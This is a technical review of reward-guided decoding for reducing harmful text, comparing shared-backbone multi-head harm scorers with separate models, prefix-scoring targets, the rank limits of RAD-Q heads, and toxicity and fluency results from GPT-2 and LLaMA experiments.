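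Sharing a network can help the heads for rare categories. By training on the many insults in the Jigsaw dataset, the network can learn to recognize misspelled swear words, hostile tone and whether a remark is aimed at someone. The threat head can use these features, even though the few threats in the dataset would not be enough to learn them.

Sharing a network can also make the heads interfere with each other. If the polite threat about the daughter who walks to school alone is labeled 0.8 for threat and 0 for insult, training moves h(x) along w_threat to raise the threat score. If most training threats were also insults, w_threat and w_insult probably point in similar directions, so this raises the insult score too. Correcting the insult score then pushes h(x) back. Training can resolve the conflict by turning the two weight vectors apart, but this requires threats that are not insults,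 and the LGBTQIA+ comments discussed earlier contained hardly any.

If the backbone is frozen, meaning training doesn't change its parameters, then training one head can neither help nor harm the others. Each head is trained on the same fixed vectors, so summing the losses gives the same result as training the heads separately. The only benefit of sharing the backbone is that it runs once for all the heads.

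#### Evidence from joint training

Researchers have long expected joint training to help with harm labels. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) trains a classifier on Jigsaw's toxicity label and five of its subtypes together, because the extra task should keep the shared layer from overfitting to the toxicity data. But *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) notes that the benefit depends on the tasks.

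The results are encouraging, but they mostly concern the general label. In the study of Arabic misogyny, three models trained to detect and categorize misogyny together were better at detection than their single-task versions. *LionGuard 2* has a seventh head that only separates safe from unsafe text, because adding it consistently raised the overall F1. For steering with separate weights, it matters more whether sharing a network helps or hurts individual heads, such as the threat head.

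Zhang and colleagues compared joint and separate training more directly, though for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity instead of harms. They built one reward model with a preference head and an attribute head on a shared backbone, and a pair of separate models whose scores they combined. They had each version pick the best of up to 405 answers to a prompt, and a larger reward model graded the picks. The separate pair did worse than a preference model alone, which they attribute to a weak attribute model. The joint model did better than both. It did about as well when they used only its preference head, so the gain apparently came from the attribute ratings improving the backbone, not just from combining two scores.

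This is good evidence that heads can help each other, but it doesn't show that they remain distinct. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average attribute score r_m and the preference score r_s of their joint model satisfy

r_m(x) ≥ c · r_s(x) − ε

for some constants c and ε. One assumption is that attribute ratings and preferences are positively related overall. The theorem does not say that ε is small, so the guarantee may be weak. They welcome the link because it lets plentiful preference data support scarce attribute ratings. For separate harm weights a close link is less welcome. Joint training could make the threat and insult heads more accurate and also more alike, in which case raising one steering weight would increasingly act like raising the other.

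A useful experiment would train a threat head alone and as one of seven, with the same backbone and data. It would then compare how well each version ranks threats above insults that contain no threat. Ranking threats above ordinary comments would be too easy a test, because a head that detected only insults would do well. Each version would need several training runs, since chance can easily change the result for such a rare label.

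### Other ways to score several qualities

One alternative is to train a separate reward model for each quality. Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method, uses separate models for different kinds of error in long answers, such as irrelevant passages and false statements, and combines their scores to train a language model. Separate models cannot interfere with each other, and a developer can replace one without retraining the rest.

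Separate reward models for each harm category need more computation than one shared model, but not always much more. By Deng and Raffel's estimates, one GPT-2 Small reward model scoring 20 candidates adds 3.4 billion operations per generated token, so seven would add 23.8 billion. With GPT-2 Large, generation would then take almost 18 times as much computation as unsteered generation, compared with 3.4 times for one shared reward model. With LLaMA 65B, seven separate models would add only 18 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a shared one. The saving is therefore a strong argument for a shared backbone when the language model is small, but a fairly weak one when it is large. Separate models also need more memory, since seven backbones have to be loaded instead of one.

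Another alternative, a single blended score, fixes the balance between harms during training. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compares three reward models for a system that handles images and text and has to balance safety against helpfulness. The first had a single head. The second, called sequential, learned two attribute scores and then, with everything else frozen, learned a further head that turned them into an overall preference. The third, called parallel, was the paper's own design. When used to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the sequential model brought only marginal improvements, and the single-head model left the system far worse than before training.

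The size of that failure is a reason for caution about its cause. RAD steers well with one score, so a single head can learn something useful. The paper's interpretation of the collapse is that its single head had not learned a meaningful reward. The way that head was trained may have contributed as much as the number of heads.

Reward models for answer quality often have the same architecture as a multi-head harm model but are trained on different labels. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, people rated answers on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and NVIDIA trained some of its Nemotron reward models to predict ratings like these. Zhang and colleagues, who used HelpSteer2's attribute ratings in their experiment, point out that such ratings are hard to collect in large numbers, so these models often score worse than models trained on plain preferences.

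ArmoRM, from 2024, adds a gate to several attribute heads. The gate is a small network that sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. For a crime novelist's prompt, a gate could reduce the weight on violence without anyone adjusting it. But the gate learns these weights from people's preferences, so it removes the control that separate steering weights are meant to give the operator.

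Some heads exist only to improve training. The two rare-harm heads in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* push the backbone to represent threats and extremism but are not used in the final prediction.

### Larger heads and written judgements

One can also ask a chat model for a verdict in words instead of reading a score from a head. Heads are still used, and the two approaches can be combined. *SafeAtlas-VL* trains three heads to imitate the verdicts of three existing safety models, including Llama Guard 4, so that one network can approximate all three with little extra computation.

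*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) directly compares heads with chat models at scoring the questions reviewers ask about scientific papers. The three objectives are whether answering takes effort, whether the question cites evidence from the paper, and whether it is grounded in the paper's content. Experts gave yes-or-no labels to 572 question-paper pairs. The resulting reward model, IntelliReward, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as a frozen backbone and has one head per objective.

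Each head has many more parameters than a single dot product would need. The model first pools the backbone's vectors for the last 50 output tokens into one vector of 2,880 numbers. Each head cuts this vector into segments and passes them through its own small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. It then combines the segments into one vector and computes a score for "yes" and one for "no". Training minimizes the sum of the three heads' cross-entropies, and took under 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The heads need 300 megabytes of memory.

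| Model | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without extra training | 56% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuned | 61% | 53% | 45% | 53% |
| IntelliReward | 70% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

Sharma and colleagues also tried simpler heads, each a small feed-forward network. With the same pooling, these averaged 65 per cent accuracy when the backbone was frozen and 67 per cent when it was trainable, compared with 72 and 73 per cent for the Transformer heads. The one-point difference between the two Transformer versions is too small to mean much. Even if all 572 pairs had been test examples, the standard error of the accuracy on one objective would be nearly two percentage points, and the real test set was smaller.

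The accuracies also need a baseline, because experts answered "no" for most questions, especially those written by models. In the paper's human evaluation, "yes" answers averaged about 29 per cent for effort, 18 for evidence and 29 for grounding across human reviewers, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-32B. If the test set had a similar mix, a head that always answered "no" would be right about 72, 82 and 71 per cent of the time, slightly more often than IntelliReward on every objective. The mix may have been different, but the accuracies alone don't show that the heads learned to recognize good questions.

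The experiment also provides no evidence on whether the heads help or interfere with each other, because the main model's backbone was frozen. Its design is too slow for steering each token. To score 20 candidates, gpt-oss-20b would have to write at least 50 tokens for each, or at least 1,000 tokens for every token of the final text. Written verdicts from a chat model are too slow for the same reason. During decoding, a reward model has to score unfinished text almost instantly, which a linear head on a small backbone can do.

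## Scoring the next token with a separate set of parameters for each category

Annotators rate finished comments, but a reward model that steers generation has to score unfinished text. The second premise of the case for separate heads is that one network can score unfinished text for every harm. The two design choices that matter here are how training turns the label of a finished text into scores for its prefixes and how each head computes a score from a prefix and a candidate token.

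### One label for every prefix

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only to compare finished texts can give an unfinished text any score without increasing its training error, so nothing guarantees that it will work on unfinished texts. In the paper's extreme example, the model outputs zero for every prefix and the correct reward at the last token. All candidates then tie until the last token, so the language model writes almost the whole text unsteered. One passage lists RAD among the methods with this flaw, but RAD trains on prefixes, as the paper notes elsewhere.

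For a comment with l tokens and label y, RAD's loss is

L = (1/S_l) · Σ_t t · (s(x_t) − y)², with S_l = l(l + 1)/2

Here x_t is the prefix containing the first t tokens, s(x_t) is its score, and the sum runs from t = 1 to l. As in Yang and Klein's FUDGE, the target for every prefix is the label of the whole text, but here later prefixes count for more. In a ten-token comment, S_l is 55, so the first prefix has 1/55 of the weight, the last has 10/55, and the last five together have 73 per cent. This makes sense because early prefixes contain little information about the label. For example, a comment that begins "The mayor is" could end in praise or abuse. Because the reward model processes text from left to right, one pass over the comment produces all l scores.

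The best score for a prefix that begins several comments is a weighted average of their labels, as Troshin and colleagues show:

s*(x) = Σ λy / Σ λ

The sums are over the comments that begin with x, and λ is the weight t/S_l. At the end of x, t is the same for all these comments, so their weights differ only because S_l depends on the length of the whole comment.

As a side effect, short comments have more influence than long ones on the score of a shared prefix. S_l is 55 for a ten-token comment and 5,050 for a hundred-token one, so the short comment has about 92 times as much influence. If "You are" begins one such short comment labelled 0.8 and one such long comment labelled 0, the plain average is 0.4, but RAD's target is 0.79. Scores for common openings therefore mostly reflect the labels of the short comments that begin with them. Most longer prefixes occur only once, so the network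 has to generalize from similar prefixes.

### Whose continuations the score averages

The averaged labels are for comments people wrote on news sites, so a RAD score estimates how harmful a text with a given beginning would be if a news commenter finished it. During generation, the language model finishes the text instead, possibly in a very different way.

Suppose that comments in the dataset that begin with "People like you should" have an average insult label of 0.3. A language model that drafts letters for a university might nearly always continue the phrase with "apply before March", so the true average for its text would be 0.02. The insult head would then steer the model away from a harmless phrase. Scores can also be too low, for example if a prompt asks for dialogue between two gangsters, who make more frequent and more serious threats than news commenters do.

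*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a different target, the value function, which is the expected reward of the finished text if the unsteered language model continues from the prefix. The paper proves that, under certain technical assumptions, training every prefix on the final reward leads to this value function if the language model wrote the training texts. The proof doesn't cover training on Jigsaw's comments, which the language model didn't write.

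Even the value function describes only the unsteered model, which would produce some harmful endings that the steered model will avoid. But Mudgal and colleagues give a good reason to use it. If the aim at each step is to raise the value as much as possible while keeping the token probabilities close to the original ones, the best solution is exactly the basic formula of guided decoding, with the unsteered model's value function as the reward.

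One way to learn this target is to train on text from the language model. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses only samples from the original, frozen model. For harm heads, a developer would need labels for all these samples, probably from a classifier trained on human ratings. The classifier's mistakes would carry over to the heads, and the samples would still contain few threats.

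Mudgal and colleagues also offer a method that can train on existing texts. For an unfinished prefix, the training target is the scorer's own prediction one token later, averaged over possible next tokens and weighted by the language model's probabilities. The actual reward is the target only at the end of a text. This replaces the commenter's choice of next word with the language model's, but it requires access to the language model during training.

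Mudgal and colleagues found it harder to train a scorer on prefixes than to train an ordinary reward model. On 1,500 test pairs of chatbot answers, an ordinary reward model picked the answer people preferred 70.9 per cent of the time. The two kinds of prefix scorer managed 62.9 and 63.1 per cent, even though they were scoring complete answers, and chance would give 50 per cent. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data was the cause. Using these scorers to steer each token made answers little more helpful and harmless than other methods did, but using them to choose among short blocks of tokens helped substantially. Toxicity is probably easier to predict from a prefix than this kind of preference, because it depends more on individual words. Veiled threats are likely to be closer to preference in difficulty.

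#### Average or best continuation

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to averaging altogether and propose scoring each prefix by its best possible continuation. In their example, one prefix leads to an answer with reward 6 half the time and reward −6 the other half, while another prefix always leads to an answer with reward 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so steering by the average favours the second prefix, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

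Scoring a prefix by its best continuation makes sense if the system reliably finds that continuation, but it suits harm reduction less well. Almost every prefix has some harmless continuation; even "I'm going to kill" can continue with "an hour at the airport". A head that scored prefixes by their least harmful continuation would give nearly every candidate a score close to zero until the text already contained the harm. When a system samples its tokens, the average harm across continuations is a better measure of the risk, even if later steering reduces that risk.

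### One reading per candidate or one per step

Troshin and colleagues call Deng and Raffel's original design RAD-V and their own RAD-Q. The letters come from reinforcement learning, where V is the value of a situation and Q is the value of an action in that situation. In text generation, the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action.

RAD-V adds each candidate to the prefix and runs it through every layer of the reward model, so k candidates require k passes per step. RAD-Q runs only the prefix through the layers and computes scores for all candidates from the result, so it needs one pass per step. To steer a 20-token continuation with k = 20, RAD-V processes 400 candidate tokens, while RAD-Q processes only 20 tokens. RAD-V also needs more memory as k grows because it stores computations for every candidate, which Deng and Raffel list as a limitation.

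Some other steering methods also need few readings. Troshin and colleagues count two per step for DExperts, which steers with an expert and an anti-expert language model. They count one for GeDi, Krause and colleagues' class-code method, but Deng and Raffel count two, which seems right because GeDi runs its model once with each code. *UniARM* describes reward models that score each candidate with the log-probability a second language model gives it, which also takes a single reading.

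The drawback of a single reading is that the candidate never passes through the network's layers. In RAD-V, a candidate such as "nose" can interact with every word of "I'll break your" before the head scores it, whereas RAD-Q has to summarize the prefix before it takes the candidate into account. Troshin and colleagues note that Han and colleagues compared the two designs and found the V-style one worked better.

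### The parameters of each head

RAD-Q's score for harm category i and candidate v is

s_i(v | x) = h(x)ᵀw_i + h(x)ᵀW_i e(v)

The vector h(x) is the backbone's summary of the prefix. Theemb​edding e(v) is the candidate token's output embedding, a vector of d numbers that GPT-2 normally uses to compute the token's logit. Each head has its own vector w_i of d numbers and its own d × d matrix W_i. The ᵀ turns a column into a row, so each product in the formula gives a single number.

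The first term is a baseline that estimates from the prefix alone how harmful the text will be. The second term is how much the candidate changes that estimate. The head computes it by multiplying h(x) by W_i to get a vector of d numbers, then taking the dot product of that vector with each candidate's embedding.

A toy example with d = 2 reproduces the invented toxicity scores for "She told him to". Let h(x) = (0.2, 0.5) and w = (0.5, 0.4), so the baseline is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Suppose multiplying h(x) by W gives (0.5, −0.1).

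| Candidate | Embedding e(v) | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | (−0.3, 0.5) | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| shut | (0.7, 0.5) | +0.30 | 0.60 |
| wait | (−0.4, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.05 |

With GPT-2 Small as the reward model, d is 768. Each head has 768 parameters in w_i and 768 × 768 = 589,824 in W_i, or 590,592 in total. Seven heads have 4,134,144 parameters, about 3.3 per cent of the model's 124 million, compared with 5,383 for seven plain linear heads. Troshin and colleagues give the width as 764 in several places. This must be a slip, because the ranks in their completion experiment fit only 768, and Deng and Raffel also give 768.

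### Training the heads on one token at a time

A training comment contains only one next token for each prefix. After "She told him to", the dataset might contain only "leave", so the loss does not directly constrain the scores of "shut", "wait" and tens of thousands of other tokens. Two parts of the training help the heads score these other tokens.

Troshin and colleagues keep the token embeddings fixed and train the rest of the network. They hope this helps the reward model generalize to tokens that weren't in its training data. GPT-2 tends to give words with similar uses similar embeddings, so a head that learns to raise its score for "idiot" should also raise it for "moron".

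The second is a regularization term, which pulls the scores of random tokens towards the baseline:

L_reg = E_v′ [(h(x)ᵀW_i e(v′))²]

For each prefix, training draws one token v′ at random from the whole vocabulary and penalizes the square of its predicted change. If nothing in the data links a token to more or less harm, this penalty pushes its predicted change toward zero. When Troshin and colleagues removed the penalty, the generated text was slightly less fluent, but toxicity fell by about as much as it did with the penalty.

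The regularization term probably has a stronger effect on rare categories. A threat head gets few examples in which a token raises the label, but it is penalized for change at every prefix of every comment, so it may end up close to the baseline almost everywhere. That would avoid many false alarms, but an operator would have to set a very high steering weight to make threats less likely. Troshin and colleagues tested the term only with the toxicity head.

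They trained RAD-Q in two ways. One used the human labels with RAD's loss. The other was distillation, in which a small or fast "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Here the teacher was the released RAD-V toxicity model, and the student minimized

(s_student(v | x) − s_teacher([x, v]))²

where [x, v] is the prefix with the candidate added. The distilled model kept text slightly more fluent at low levels of toxicity. Troshin and colleagues suggest that this is because human labels for the same short prefix conflict, whereas the teacher always gives it the same score. Distillation has another possible advantage that they didn't use. A teacher can score any candidate for any prefix, so it could also supply targets for the continuations that are missing from the data.

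Two smaller experiments on toxicity, with 1,000 prompts each, compared design choices for the head. Training with squared error gave a slightly better balance of toxicity and fluency than training with cross-entropy, and a non-linear head did about as well as the linear one. Neither experiment tested rare harms, where the argument for cross-entropy is strongest.

### What happens when several heads steer at once

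Troshin and colleagues steer with one head, so they do not work out what the formula implies for several. The derivation is short. Subtracting all seven harm scores, each with its own steering weight, gives

z′(v | x) = z(v | x) − Σ_i β_i h(x)ᵀw_i − Σ_i β_i h(x)ᵀW_i e(v)

#### The baselines cancel

The middle term does not contain v, so it shifts every candidate's logit by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. In the toy example, removing the baseline of 0.30 from all three scores raises the steered logits from 1.6, −0.9 and 0.8 to 2.8, 0.3 and 2.0, but the probabilities remain 65, 5 and 29 per cent.

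The baseline h(x)ᵀw_i therefore has no effect on which token the system samples, so only the matrices W_i steer the text. The baseline still helps in training, because it lets W_i mainly capture differences between candidates. It can also serve as a warning. If h(x)ᵀw_threat is already high, the operator can stop generation or restart it, which steering alone can't do.

The cancellation requires the raw scores to enter the logits unchanged. It fails if the code limits scores to the range from 0 to 1, as IBM's version of RAD does, or passes them through a sigmoid. It also fails under rules that increase a head's weight when its score crosses a threshold.

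#### The matrices collapse into one

The last term simplifies because h(x) and e(v) are the same for every head:

Σ_i β_i h(x)ᵀW_i e(v) = h(x)ᵀ M e(v), with M = Σ_i β_i W_i

Once the operator has chosen the seven weights, the system can add up the seven weighted matrices and store the result. At each step it then multiplies h(x) by one matrix instead of seven, so steering with seven heads takes no more computation than steering with one. This saves only about 4 per cent of the computation per token, because one such multiplication takes about 1.2 million arithmetic operations and seven take 8.3 million, while the backbone needs about 170 million. If each user has different weights, it may be simpler to keep the matrices separate.

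For any fixed set of weights, the seven heads collapse into a single matrix M, so they steer exactly as a single head with that matrix would. If the backbone is frozen and every comment has all seven labels, training that single head directly on the weighted sum of the labels would give the same least-squares solution. The advantage of separate heads is that one can choose different weights later without more training.

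The formula also provides a better test of whether two heads differ than comparing their total scores, which may be highly correlated just because both baselines rise in hostile text. The baselines do not affect which token is chosen, so the test compares the changes h(x)ᵀW_i e(v) across the top-k candidates for many prefixes. If the insult head's changes are always about 1.2 times the toxicity head's, then raising the insult weight by 1 has about the same effect as raising the toxicity weight by 1.2, and the two weights give the operator only one control. This test needs no new annotations or generated text.

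### The rank limit

The scores from one head form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. If each token's score were the same after every prefix, as with a fixed list of bad words, all rows would be identical and the rank would be 1.

RAD-Q computes each row as a linear function of the d numbers in h(x), so its table has a rank of at most d. Troshin and colleagues derive this limit for one head, but it also applies to all seven together. Placing their tables side by side makes each prefix's row seven times as long, but every number in the row still comes from the same d numbers. At d = 768, the combined table therefore has a rank of at most 768, however many parameters the matrices W_i contain. RAD-V has no such limit, because it passes each candidate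 through non-linear layers together with the prefix.

Language models have the same problem, known as the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the width d is too small for the rank of the true log-probabilities, the model must get the next-token probabilities wrong in at least one context. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the bottleneck affects how models learn as well as what they can represent. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) attached output layers of limited rank to frozen language models. The results suggest that the output layer is not a major constraint for wide models but may hurt narrow ones. This is relevant to RAD, whose usual reward model is narrow, although predicting the next word is harder than scoring harm.

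Some theoretical results appear to contradict the limit. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) claims to prove that one-reading reward models can steer towards any distribution that traditional reward models can reach in the usual reinforcement-learning framework. Xu and colleagues also argue that V-style and Q-style models are equivalent. Troshin and colleagues respond that the equivalence relies on a network that can produce any set of scores, which a real output layer of width d can't do.

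#### Pairs of names

Training data fills in only a few cells of the table. The rank question is then a matrix completion problem: what is the lowest rank at which one can fill in the remaining cells without changing the known ones? Troshin and colleagues give an example in which even missing cells do not help. Suppose a rule allows some full names and blocks others, with a reward of 1 for an allowed pair, 0 for a blocked pair, and no data for the rest. With invented names, the table might be:

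| Prefix ends in | Moreno | Novak | Okafor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table has ones on the diagonal and zeros below it, whatever numbers replace the question marks. A table like this always has full rank, so n names need rank n. With more than 768 pairs, a RAD-Q head on GPT-2 Small can't fit the rule exactly.

Troshin and colleagues tested this with 1,024 first names and 1,024 last names. RAD-V reached a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's remained above 0.0001. This confirms the theory. The example proves that RAD-Q can't reproduce every rule exactly, but it doesn't prove that RAD-Q would steer badly on this one. Some tables of rank 768 have 0.75 in every diagonal cell and values typically within about 0.014 of zero elsewhere. Their mean squared error relative to a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere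 is 0.00024. A head with those scores would still rank "Novak" far above "Moreno" after "Ben".

The example is most relevant to harms that depend on arbitrary combinations. The word "windbag" is insulting after many different prefixes, so it adds little to the rank. Defamation and breaches of privacy depend more on the prefix, because a claim may be true of one person and false of another, and an address breaches privacy only when it follows the right person's name. Both are among the chatbot categories that Jigsaw does not label.

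#### Measured ranks

To test whether RAD-V uses its greater flexibility, Troshin and colleagues computed full rows of its score table for randomly chosen prefixes, both for the toxicity model and for a sentiment model trained on Amazon reviews. In both cases the rank tended to stay below the width of 768, which is far smaller than the vocabulary.

They then tested whether the training labels themselves need a high rank. Prefixes with a single known continuation add at most 1 to the rank, because one can fill the whole row with the known value. For the other prefixes, they searched for low-rank tables that came as close as possible to the known cells:

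| Rank | Mean squared error, Jigsaw toxicity | Mean squared error, Amazon sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all zeros) | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 255 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |
| 511 | 0.0000077 | 0.000097 |
| 767 | 0.00000047 | 0.00000066 |

For toxicity, rank 255 removes more than 99.9 per cent of the error. The typical remaining error is about 0.006 per cell, which would shift a logit by 0.6 at a steering weight of 100. At rank 767, the shift would be 0.07.

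These errors measure how well a low-rank table fits the known cells, not how well it predicts the missing ones. This matters because steering depends on comparisons within a row, and most rows have only one known cell. Filling such a row with its known value fits the data perfectly but gives every candidate the same score, so it provides no steering. The distilled RAD-Q reduced toxicity with about the same loss of fluency as its RAD-V teacher, which is better evidence that the limit does little harm to toxicity steering.

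The analysis covers only toxicity and sentiment, so there is no comparable evidence for the rarer categories. The same error thresholds would not necessarily work for them either. Troshin and colleagues treat 0.001 as a small error, but even a head that gave every comment the same threat score would have an error of only about 0.0023. A useful test for threats would measure the error relative to that figure, or only on the prefixes of threatening comments.

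The shared limit could also matter more with seven heads than with one. If each category needed 255 patterns of its own, the seven would need 1,785, more than twice what the backbone can supply. The true number is surely much lower because the labels overlap heavily, but more distinct harms would use up more of the limit. Troshin and colleagues call for further work on whether some patterns of toxicity need a high rank, since both of their models produced low-rank scores.

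## What steering away from toxicity achieves and costs

Deng and Raffel, and Troshin and colleagues, tested their reward models on harmful text by steering with the toxicity score alone. The results show how much one score can change a language model's output, and what the drawbacks are.

### The test

Both papers use a test that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts. It takes 10,000 prompts from the non-toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues' 2020 collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages. For each prompt, GPT-2 Large writes 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens while a GPT-2 Small reward model steers it, which gives 250,000 continuations for every setting.

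Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, then gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1. Average max toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. If 24 continuations are harmless and one scores 0.8, the prompt contributes 0.8 to the average and counts as toxic. Both figures therefore describe the most toxic of 25 continuations, and a typical continuation is less toxic.

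The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2 XL, predicts the text. A perplexity of 11 means that GPT-2 XL's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually mean more fluent text. Diversity is the number of different pairs of adjacent words divided by the length of the text, so repetitive text has a low value.

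### GPT-2 in 2023

Deng and Raffel's results with 20 candidates per step were as follows.

| Steering weight β | Average max toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Diversity (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.2% | 15.93 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.97 | 0.76 |

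At β = 100, average max toxicity is 61 per cent lower than without steering, while perplexity is 21 per cent higher. Raising β from 100 to 300 lowers toxicity by only another 0.049 and raises perplexity by a further 46 per cent. At such weights the reward increasingly outweighs the language model's probabilities, so the system picks tokens that fit the sentence badly. Considering more candidate tokens makes this worse. With k = 50 and β = 300, toxicity is again 0.099, but perplexity reaches 32.84.

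The loss of diversity at low weights probably has little to do with the reward. Diversity drops to 0.81 at β = 10 and stays there up to β = 100, but it is 0.84 with 50 candidates (k = 50). This suggests that the limit of 20 candidates caused most of the initial drop. In their LLaMA experiments, Deng and Raffel generated the unsteered text by nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9, and they say that this followed the earlier experiments. Their table has no row for 20 candidates with β = 0, so the reward's effect on the first fall in toxicity is hard to separate from that of the change in sampling method.

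RAD also did well against other methods. DExperts had a toxicity of 0.201 and a perplexity of 32.41, and GeDi had 0.242 and 60.03. Quark, which trains the language model itself, had 0.196 and 12.47, close to RAD at β = 50. But Deng and Raffel copied Quark's published result because Quark trains against Perspective's scores, whereas they scored the output of most other methods again.

### Why scores from different years do not mix

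Jigsaw updates Perspective, so the same text can get a different score a year later. A table that mixes scores from different versions can therefore be misleading, as in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025). Its table lists a toxicity of 0.520 for PPLM, the gradient method, and 0.385 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, which suggests that steering made the model much more toxic. When Deng and Raffel rescored both in 2023, they got 0.376 for PPLM and 0.384 for GPT-2 Large. DExperts has a toxicity of 0.314 in the 2025 table and 0.201 in Deng and Raffel's, but its perplexity is 32.41 in both, so the texts were probably the same and only the scorer had changed.

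Perplexities are similarly hard to compare across papers. The 2025 table lists 25.57 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, while Deng and Raffel report 11.31. DExperts' perplexity is nearly three times the lower baseline but only about a quarter above the higher one. Troshin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by sampling from DExperts and RAD-Q in the same way on 1,000 prompts, and still found that RAD-Q balanced toxicity and fluency better.

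Deng and Raffel queried Perspective in May and June 2023, and Troshin and colleagues did so in June and July 2024. Differences between RAD-Q's scores and the 2023 scores could therefore come from changes in Perspective rather than from the models, so Troshin and colleagues ran RAD-V again. The table gives their average max toxicity for k = 20, with perplexity in brackets.

| β | RAD-V, rerun | RAD-Q, distilled from RAD-V | RAD-Q, trained on human labels |
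|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 (11.73) | 0.301 (11.70) | 0.278 (11.71) |
| 50 | 0.184 (12.09) | 0.212 (11.98) | 0.185 (12.26) |
| 100 | 0.149 (12.64) | 0.160 (12.67) | 0.143 (14.79) |
| 200 | 0.115 (14.98) | 0.117 (15.78) | 0.113 (25.31) |
| 300 | 0.099 (19.08) | 0.097 (24.53) | 0.102 (45.82) |

RAD-V's toxicity scores in the rerun were within 0.001 of the 2023 scores at every weight. The rerun was needed to establish this, because the DExperts figures show that such agreement can't be assumed.

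The same steering weight has different effects with different reward models, so a fair comparison uses settings that give equal toxicity. At toxicity levels down to about 0.15, the three models have similar perplexities, though the label-trained model's is already somewhat higher. At about 0.10 the differences are much larger, with perplexities of 19, 25 and 46. Troshin and colleagues call the label-trained model's fluency "slightly worse", which is accurate for moderate steering but not for the highest weights.

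MAUVE compares steered and unsteered text as two collections, and a score of 1 means no measured difference. At β = 100, all three models score between 0.93 and 0.95. At β = 300, the distilled RAD-Q scores 0.75 and RAD-V 0.69, so RAD-V's text is further from what the language model would have written without steering, though it has lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL. Replacing Perspective with an open toxicity classifier gave the same ranking of the models.

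### Larger and newer language models

The GPT-2 Small reward model was much less effective on Meta's LLaMA models. Deng and Raffel report that at β = 100, average max toxicity fell by 31 per cent for LLaMA 65B, from 0.337 to 0.232, and by a similar amount for LLaMA 7B, from 0.338 to 0.221. At β = 500, the 65B model's toxicity fell to 0.133, but its perplexity rose from 10.42 to 28.64 and its diversity fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

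Deng and Raffel blame mismatched tokens, which would matter when LLaMA splits a word into two pieces that GPT-2 treats as a single token. The reward model then scores the first piece alone, in a form that was rare in its training data. Troshin and colleagues avoided the mismatch by steering LLaMA-2 with a reward model built from TinyLlama, which splits text the same way. With RAD-V at β = 100, toxicity was 0.123 for the 7B model and 0.128 for the 13B model. These results fit Deng and Raffel's explanation but don't prove it, because TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-2 Small, and may simply score toxicity more accurately.

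Steering also takes more computation with a larger reward model or more candidates. Deng and Raffel's estimate of 3.4 times the computation for GPT-2 Large assumes 20 candidates; with 50 it would be about 7 times. With TinyLlama scoring 20 candidates for LLaMA-2 7B, generation would need roughly four times as much computation as without steering. RAD-Q, which reads the prefix once per step, would add about 15 per cent in that case and about 12 per cent for GPT-2 Large with a GPT-2 Small reward model. This is a strong reason to choose RAD-Q when the reward model has to come from the language model's own family.

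Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran RAD on three newer models, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B. They compared it with their own method, which adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt, rather than the choice of tokens, until the continuation scores below 0.5. They report that their method usually gave the best balance of toxicity and fluency. However, they drew three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary sampling. Results can also vary between language models of similar size: *UniDetox* (2025) reports that DExperts worked poorly on OPT-6.7B and better on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

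Saglam and Kalogerias chose models without safety training because these produce toxic text more readily, and the LLaMA-2 models that Troshin and colleagues steered were also base versions. The formula applies equally to an instruction-tuned chatbot, but the benefit would probably be smaller. Such a chatbot seldom insults anyone after a harmless prompt, so there is less for steering to remove, and most of the remaining abuse probably follows prompts that invite it.

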